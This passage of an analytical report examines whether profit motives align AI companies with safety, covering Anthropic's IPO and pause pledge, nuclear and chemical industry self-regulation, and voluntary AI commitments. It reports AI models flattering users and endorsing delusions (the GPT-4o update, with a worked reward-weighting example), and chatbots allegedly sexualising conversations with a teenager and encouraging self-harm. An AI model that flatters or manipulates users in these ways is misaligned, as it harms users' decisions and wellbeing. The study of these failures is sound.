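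In November METR criticised the company's August risk report as well, finding that it understated the acceleration. It also published its own investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

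Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers accelerate. This is a sensible safety concern, since a reckless competitor could use the evidence to speed up its AI research, but the redactions also protected Anthropic's business from competitors of any kind, including careful ones. Because METR had seen the evidence, it was able to publish a conclusion that Anthropic's own report had not reached. Without that access, outsiders would have had only the company's more reassuring account.

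Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's figure and the threshold measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. The company may have acted early out of caution, and it also had a legal reason to be candid, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors.

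The announcement did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Version 3.0 prescribes security projects, monitoring, alignment tests and reports at that threshold. Under the 2023 pledge, the company would have had to check whether its safeguards were adequate for the next level and pause if they weren't. The danger marked by the threshold is also a commercial goal for Anthropic. Mowshowitz found in the October prospectus that the company's central business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed.

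### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement criticising the company. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its main complaint was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawal of the pause pledge. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

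Some signatories were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They could agree that Anthropic was hypocritical without agreeing about what it should do, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about whether it should pause. However, the organisers' two specific charges match the company's own documents fairly well.

It would be harder to show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. Meta and xAI publish far less about the dangers of their models, and neither lets an independent trust choose a majority of its board. The statement's supporters can answer that Anthropic attracts staff and customers by presenting itself as the careful company, so the public should judge it by that claim.

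At the Nasdaq the next day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as much time training and releasing its models as it needed to be sure that they were safe and that people could control them. He said the company would not give in to business or political pressure. NPR presents this as his response to worries about the new shareholders, and it also answers much of the statement. But it is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which Mowshowitz read as saying that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic had also already changed its written policy, and a promise made in a speech is easier to drop than a written one.

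### Money that Anthropic turned down

Anthropic gave up business on principle in the same week that it withdrew the pause pledge. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The contract was worth up to $200 million, which is small compared with the company's later revenue. But the Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to every business that works for the military. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the label was unlawful retaliation.

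The refusal meets most of the conditions for evidence against the second prediction. No law required it, and Anthropic kept refusing after the government had made the consequences clear. The refusal also won the company admirers, and customers abroad may have liked seeing it resist the American military. But nobody could have known in February that the admiration would be worth more than the lost sales, or that the court would side with Anthropic.

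In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control. In a public statement about the Pentagon dispute, Amodei put the cost at several hundred million dollars. The decision also served the company's interests, because it kept Claude away from firms that might have used it to train competing models and supported Anthropic's argument that authoritarian governments shouldn't lead in AI. In 2026 the company also kept Mythos Preview off the general market, which may have cost it billions of dollars.

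All three decisions restricted who could use Claude or what they could use it for, while Anthropic's engineers kept building stronger models. Pausing that development would hurt Anthropic far more than any of these refusals, because competitors could take its customers, its researchers and perhaps the lead. Anthropic's leaders have the votes to order a pause and enough cash to survive it for a while, so if they judge a model too dangerous and continue anyway, it will not be because shareholders forced them to.

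## Chatbots that please their users, where revenue and safety conflict

A chatbot company has to please its users as well as its shareholders, and some of what pleases users can harm them. A chatbot that praises every idea, is always available to talk and acts like a devoted friend is pleasant to use, but it can also talk someone into a bad decision or take the place of their real friends. Unlike invented facts, which annoy customers, flattery may attract them, at least for a while.

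### How training on approval produces flattery

Researchers call this fault sycophancy. It can come from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a kind in which several reward signals score each response for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like it. What the model learns depends on how much weight the engineers give each signal.

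Suppose someone asks about a plan to put their savings into a restaurant. An honest answer says the plan leaves no money for rent, and a flattering one calls it inspired. A general quality signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and quality has the rest, the totals are

honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

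flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as w, the weight on users' ratings, is below one third. At a weight of 0.2, it scores 0.74 against 0.66 for the flattering answer, but at 0.4 it scores 0.68 against 0.72. An engineer who doubled the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 because users' ratings seemed informative would unintentionally produce a chatbot that flatters its users.

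The usual test before release, an A/B test, may not catch the mistake. The company gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. But the model has just been trained to get good ratings, so flattery improves the test results too. The damage comes later, when the restaurant fails, and the owner may never connect it with the chatbot. The owner's family also lose money, but they were not asked to rate the answer.

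### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had the following evidence before the release:

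| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users |

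The update had good numbers, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". It also admitted that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

The new version gave uncritical praise to almost any idea and supported users' delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with personality or deception block a release even when A/B test results were good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

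Users and the press seem to have forced the quick reversal. OpenAI says it was monitoring early use and feedback, and Willison (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. No court or regulator could have acted in four days. The reversal was also easy because OpenAI still had the old model.

OpenAI's account fits the idea that success distorts judgement, because managers trusted the evidence that customers were happy over the evidence that something was wrong. Nothing in it suggests that anyone knew the update was harmful and released it for the money. The episode also fits the critics' first prediction, that companies do the safety work that improves the product. This flattery was so extreme that people mocked it. Milder flattery would be a harder test, because users might enjoy it and never complain.

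OpenAI faced the opposite pressure in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored access for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

Customers had helped to end the April update, but in August they got OpenAI to bring back a model that some of them were strongly attached to. This shows that a company can lose goodwill by withdrawing a model its users are attached to, whether or not the attachment is good for them. Restoring the model may still have been reasonable, since some people simply preferred its writing and the restored version was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

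### Character.AI

Users' attachment to chatbots was much of what Character.AI offered. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on AI at Google, launched the company in 2021. Its app lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or invent their own. The company raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders.

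In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, that it had sexualised conversations with him, and that it encouraged him to take his own life. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* also reports her claim that the app's design manipulated users by presenting the chatbot as a real person. Other families sued over sexual content and over chatbots that they said had encouraged self-harm or violence.

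No court has found that these allegations are true. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are correct and asks whether the law would give her a remedy. Conway held that the app counts as a product where the claims concern defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

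The company had argued that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. Conway was "not prepared" to decide "at this stage" that their output is speech, according to a news report published by Middle Tennessee State University. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so a later court could still have accepted part of that defence. But the ruling meant that chatbot companies could no longer expect courts to dismiss such cases early.

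Five months later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18, though they could still make one-off stories and videos. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) linked the decision to mounting lawsuits and pressure from regulators, and Fortune (2026) noted that such changes might protect the company from further legal action. The company said it cared about safety and may have meant it, but it had offered these chats to teenagers for years and ended them a year after Garcia sued.

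Duffy reported that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, on terms that were not immediately public. They settled, so no jury would decide whether the app was defective or had contributed to Setzer's death.

The Kentucky Attorney General sued the company that month, alleging that the age limit was not a complete ban and that the company still had no effective way to check ages. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project helps to bring cases against chatbot companies, said in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that the limit did not change the incentives behind the design, and that the design could also manipulate adults. The most prominent lawsuits and the company's most drastic change both concerned minors, so the courts seem to have influenced who could use the product more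 than how it worked.

### How much of the bankruptcy was due to the lawsuits

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company's accounts suggest that the operational ones would have been serious by themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays these figures from the chief executive's court declaration:

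| Period | Average monthly spending on computing |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million |
| 2025 | $10 million |
| January to August 2026 | about $7 million |

Character.AI's total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, so the company never earned enough to pay for its computing, let alone its staff or lawyers. Larger rivals also lose money on chatbots, but they can raise more from investors or cover the losses with advertising revenue. The lawsuits may have made investors less willing to rescue Character.AI, though their cost is not public.

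Safety measures may also have driven away some of its users. 404 Media describes a backlash in 2026 against content filters, age checks, advertisements and a cheaper model that one user called "lobotomized". These changes came at about the same time, so it is impossible to say how many people left because of the safety measures.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a company owned by an investment fund won the platform at a December auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Both deals still needed a judge's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats, and Character.ai says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section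 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that under-18s' accounts will not go to the buyer.

### Meta's rules for talking to children

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Attorneys general also wrote to AI companies that month. Their letter cited an earlier Wall Street Journal investigation that had found Meta's chatbots engaging in sexual role-play with accounts labelled as underage, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*.

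The rules are troubling because employees wrote them to describe what the company would accept, whereas a model can say things its makers never intended. Deleting a few sentences would have cost Meta almost nothing, which suggests that nobody with enough authority objected before the press did.

### Addiction and loss of skill

Lawsuits and news stories usually need an identifiable victim, and gradual harms may not produce one. *Brainrot* argues that AI developers and researchers neglect two such harms: addiction to chatbots, and deskilling, in which people lose skills they leave to a machine. It found only two papers on addiction at leading AI conferences in 2025, and none on deskilling. It also found that seven developers' technical documents from 2022 to 2025 covered these subjects far less than hate speech, weapons or false statements.

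The evidence of harm is suggestive but fairly weak:

- In a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to depend on it more. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more.
- A survey of almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps linked a chatbot's agreeableness and constant availability to addiction, but found no significant effect of either on well-being.
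- Doctors who had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies performed substantially worse without it.
- In an experiment with 52 inexperienced programmers, those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it.

The friendship survey is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the market to make AI safe, because it suggests that a feature can keep customers without making them better off. But the survey used self-reports from a single point in time, as most studies of chatbot addiction do. *Brainrot* acknowledges this weakness, and also that its keyword searches would have missed some relevant work.

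OpenAI took part in the loneliness study, and the experiment with programmers came from Anthropic. A company worried only about sales would have had reason to suppress both sets of results, so their publication is modest evidence against the critics' third prediction, that embarrassing findings stay unpublished.

*Brainrot* lists commercial incentives as only one of five reasons for the neglect. The law pushes companies towards other problems, such as discrimination and illegal content. Dependence is also hard to detect because it develops over many conversations, so a reviewer can't see it in a single answer. Researchers prefer problems where they can make quick progress, and universities tend to follow the companies' agenda.

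Money matters more for remedies. The paper proposes chatbots that ask users to think for themselves, suggest breaks or, for people at risk, shut off after a certain time. Companies already limit usage on free accounts, but they do so to save money. Limits to protect users' health would reduce traffic, so companies are unlikely to adopt them voluntarily, according to the paper. Regulators in China have announced measures that include time limits and reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

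The incentive to keep people talking depends on how a company earns its money. A subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month and chats all day costs the company more in computing than one who chats for ten minutes, though both may renew. A company that sells advertising earns more from each extra hour of chat. If profit drives this neglect, chatbots that carry advertisements should become clingier than those that don't. Character.AI introduced advertisements in mid-2025, when it was already losing money.

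### Can liability align owners with the public?

Character.AI's treatment of teenagers is the best evidence here that liability works. The company restricted its product before any jury had awarded damages, apparently because it expected more lawsuits. OpenAI faces similar cases, including one over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family says ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines and other help more than 100 times, according to AEI, a think tank. AEI expects more lawsuits because law firms are now specialising in them.

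State attorneys general have also begun to treat flattery as a defect. In a letter on the Iowa Attorney General's website, attorneys general call sycophantic answers "dark patterns", designs that undermine people's ability to make their own choices. In December 2025 a coalition of 42 attorneys general demanded better safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025).

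Lawsuits can deter too much as well as too little. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Liability can also make companies less candid. OpenAI admitted that it had released an update despite its testers' doubts, and any lawyer suing the company over sycophancy could quote that admission. A company more worried about lawsuits might not have published the admission, or might have stopped asking testers for their impressions.

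Even a successful lawsuit may not make the people who profited pay. Google rehired Character.AI's founders the year Garcia sued. She named them as defendants and they joined the settlement, but its terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they paid anything. Character.AI had between $50 million and $100 million in assets when it filed for bankruptcy. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell those assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. A family with an unsettled claim would then usually have to share the proceeds with other creditors instead of suing the buyer.

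A $200 million verdict would have wiped out Character.AI's shareholders, so the prospect of a $2 billion verdict gave them no extra reason for care. Much richer companies face the same problem when the harm is large enough. At $10 million for each death, an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, more than six times the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected before its sale of shares. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

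Liability also works badly for harms that are small for each person but affect millions. A programmer who never learned to debug code could hardly prove what the lost skill was worth, or that a chatbot was to blame. Deaths like Setzer's fall between these extremes, because they are terrible enough for a family to sue over, the company's records may preserve the conversations, and a large company can afford to pay.

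For the largest risks, the law would have to make owners pay before a disaster. Legislators could require a developer to buy insurance before releasing a model, or courts could award extra damages for a small accident that might easily have been a huge one. Either measure would make the company pay for risk while it still could. But an insurer or a judge would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the developer would own much of the evidence.

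## Self-regulation in the nuclear and chemical industries

Courts act after harm is done, and government inspectors often know less about a technology than the engineers they inspect. An industry can also police its own members, who understand the technology and may suffer for one another's mistakes. American nuclear utilities and chemical companies both tried this after disasters turned the public against them, and the results were very different.

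### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, each utility had run its plants largely without regard to the others. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), quotes INPO's first chairman on why: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Another accident anywhere in the country could have closed all their plants.

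The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and one or two more on the report. Among other things, they watched the operators handle simulated emergencies.

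INPO then graded the site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, 40 to 50 percent got a 2, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The other executives had good reason both to embarrass a weak plant's owner and to help the plant, and they sometimes lent it staff.

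The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns, can read them at INPO's office and charges the best plants less. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its cover, and none has ever left. This insurance pays for the utility's losses, such as damaged equipment and lost production. A federal law limits what the utility owes the public. But a meltdown bad enough to harm the neighbours would also wreck the reactor, so a utility that protects its plant also does a lot to protect the public.

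### The regulator behind the institute

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can close a reactor, and INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants. The best-known case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported safety problems from December 1984 onward, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

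The oil spill commission treats this as the moment when INPO proved its power. But peer pressure alone had not worked on that company. INPO had been complaining for years by then, and it took a government order to close the plant.

Because INPO keeps its reports confidential, utilities can be frank with its inspectors, but people who live near a plant can't read what the inspectors found. The anti-nuclear Critical Mass Project obtained some of the reports and compared them with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the NRC's reports for 1992 and 1993 mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO had found. Some of the omitted shortcomings may have been too minor to break any rule, since INPO's standards are higher than the law's. GAO's *Nuclear regulation*, a review by Congress's auditors, however, found no evidence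 that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors did become safer. The oil spill commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall since the 1980s in what it calls "collective radiation accident rates". More recent figures come from INPO itself. Its head of industry strategy, Jeff Place, says in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that almost 70 percent of stations now need only INPO's lowest level of attention. Between 2020 and 2030, INPO also aims to halve the number of events that could lead to something worse, and Place says the industry has beaten its target every year.

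It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that MIT researchers modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But their result depends on an assumption about what would have happened without INPO, which nobody observed.

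Inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002, after years of inspections by both INPO and the NRC, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

Commercial interest probably also helped. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a plant that breaks down less often earns more. Some evidence comes from the utilities' sale of about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved and the reactors produced more electricity after the sales, though some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected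 problems in the data and methods of such research and found much smaller and less significant effects on safety. The profit motive seems to have done no obvious harm here, under a strict regulator and with INPO still inspecting.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

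Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could have complied by making any small reduction, even in office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

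King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They studied 3,606 American chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned a third of the plants.

By law, the plants had to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used 246 of these chemicals and weighted them by how dangerous they were:

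toxic emissions = the sum, over all chemicals, of pounds released ÷ reportable quantity

The reportable quantity is the smallest accidental spill that a company must report to the government. It is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. King and Lenox then compared each plant's score with the score they would expect for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry, and tracked how the difference changed from year to year.

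Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses, they improved more slowly. A stricter analysis, based on changes when firms joined or left, showed no significant difference, but few firms joined or left. Dirtier firms were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's good reputation.

Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. If every company had joined, as every nuclear utility joined INPO, the association could easily have claimed credit for this. The comparison with non-members makes that claim doubtful, but it has other possible explanations. Non-members' progress sped up after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the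 start.

### Fewer accidents, but no cleaner

Responsible Care looks better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main method, which is meant to correct for which firms chose to join, gave a reduction of 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3 percent. A second method, which compares similar members and non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66, or about 15 percent of the same starting rate. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods found a reduction.

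An explosion destroys a company's equipment, injures its workers and stops production, whereas steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If members did reduce accidents but not emissions, they did the safety work that also protected the owners, as critics of AI companies would predict.

When Lenox presented further results in 2002, an industry representative answered criticism of the programme by telling the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the programme required members to obtain outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions in a study of 821 plants from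 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents in a study of 1,136 plants over the same period.

Certification could have had an effect too small to detect in these results. One likely explanation for the lack of a clear effect is that an outside auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without showing that the system reduces pollution. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, spend two weeks watching how a plant runs.

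Responsible Care did appear to protect the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how chemical companies' share prices changed after an accident at another company's plant. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent, and afterwards it was negligible. The protection came when the accident was at a member's plant, and it benefited non-members as much as members.

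If members were having fewer accidents and responding to them better, investors may have been right to worry less. But a programme that calms investors and the public can also remove the pressure that led companies to start it. King and Lenox point out that a trade association, unlike a fishermen's union, which has to protect the fish, can protect its members by changing what people think of them.

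### What made the difference

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Very strong, since one accident could stop the whole industry | Strong after Bhopal, weaker once the programme began | Partial, since a scandal may bring rules for everyone but may also send customers to a rival |
| Number of firms | 26 utilities in 2011 | About 1,500, of which 160 belonged in 1996 | A handful in the US and several in China |
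| Inspection | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | The companies themselves, with outside certifiers from 2005 | Mostly the developers themselves, with outsiders by agreement |
| Penalties | Embarrassment among peers, dearer insurance, possible closure | Expulsion, which never happened in the first decade | Bad publicity and lawsuits, but little that other developers can impose |
| Regulator in reserve | The NRC, which can close a reactor | Environmental regulators, who enforce the law but not the programme's codes | No US agency that licenses models as the NRC licenses reactors |
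| Harm to the owner | A meltdown destroys the reactor | Large for an explosion, small for steady pollution | A model can harm strangers and still be worth selling |
| Competition | Mostly local monopolies when INPO began | Many separate markets | Racing for the lead |

The two older industries differ in every row of the table, so comparing them can't establish which condition matters most. King and Lenox think that informed outsiders with the power to punish may be essential, and they cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The later results fit this view, since outside certification without serious penalties changed little. The oil spill commission adds that the body that polices an industry should not also lobby for it. The American Petroleum Institute did both, and people in the oil business told the commission that its standards had sunk to the "lowest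 common denominator". The chemical association had also begun as a lobby against harmful regulation.

On most of these points AI developers look more like the chemical companies, though there are few enough of them to meet privately, which is an advantage. Their joint promises would need inspectors and penalties to work as INPO does. Even then, AI developers would differ from the nuclear utilities because they compete with each other. In 1979 a utility in Ohio could not take customers from one in Georgia, so it lost nothing by lending engineers to a struggling plant there. An AI developer that lent engineers to a rival would help it compete, and the engineers would return knowing the rival's secrets.

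INPO also had years to learn what a well-run plant looks like, and the plants changed slowly. An inspection every two years would be little use for a company that releases several models a year. And the utilities acted only after a frightening accident they survived. AI developers might get a similar warning, but the worst accidents their own leaders describe would leave nobody alive to learn from them.

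New nuclear companies are a rough test of what happens when competition and haste enter the industry. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. President Trump had set the programme a goal of starting reactors by 4 July. Place told Gallier that new developers understandably want to protect their designs, and INPO has been negotiating confidentiality agreements so that they will talk to it. There are also more innocent reasons to wait, since many of the companies have nothing built to inspect and INPO designed its methods for large conventional reactors. One of the nine, Oklo, hoped to join within the year.

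The NRC has been planning fewer inspections, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, defends this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is reasonable for the old utilities, which have submitted to INPO for more than 40 years, but weak for start-ups that haven't joined. INPO's influence over even the old utilities has always depended partly on the regulator.

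## What AI companies promised in public and what they did

Frontier developers have no equivalent of INPO, but they have made joint safety promises to governments three times. Seven American companies made eight commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI).

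| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with nine more by July 2024 | 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), with four more later | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Main promises | Test models before release, guard them against theft, share information about risks, label AI-made images and sound, and report on significant new models | Publish a safety framework that defines intolerable risks, and don't build or release a model that can't be kept below them | Set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
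| Deadline | None | The Paris summit of February 2025 | None at first, then 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | An auditor hired by each company |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The Seoul promise was the most demanding of the three, because companies agreed not to develop a model at all if its risks couldn't be controlled. The 2026 accord doesn't mention stopping development, but it is the only one that commits every signatory to an outside audit.

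### How well the companies kept the first two promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into more specific requirements and gave credit only for those they found public evidence a company had met. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, while Apple, which had joined a year after the first seven companies, got 13 percent. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy the model. They averaged 17 percent on this, and 11 companies scored zero.

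Companies probably neglect security less than those zeros suggest. They have good commercial reasons to guard their models, since a stolen model is a lost product, and describing their security in detail would help thieves. A study of public documents measures what companies disclose as well as what they do. Suppose one company meets 24 of 30 requirements but publishes evidence for only 12, while another meets 15 and publishes evidence for all of them. The first company does more but scores 40 percent, and the second scores 50 percent.

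Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Before May 2024, anyone scoring OpenAI this way would have credited it with reserving a fifth of its computing power for alignment, because it had said so. A company can also score low without breaking a promise, because several of the 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and signatories such as Adobe and Palantir might never build one.

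The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more than these promises. A panel of experts grades each company on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire so they can describe practices they haven't published, but not every company replies, and the institute has to take the answers largely on trust. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got a D or slightly worse.

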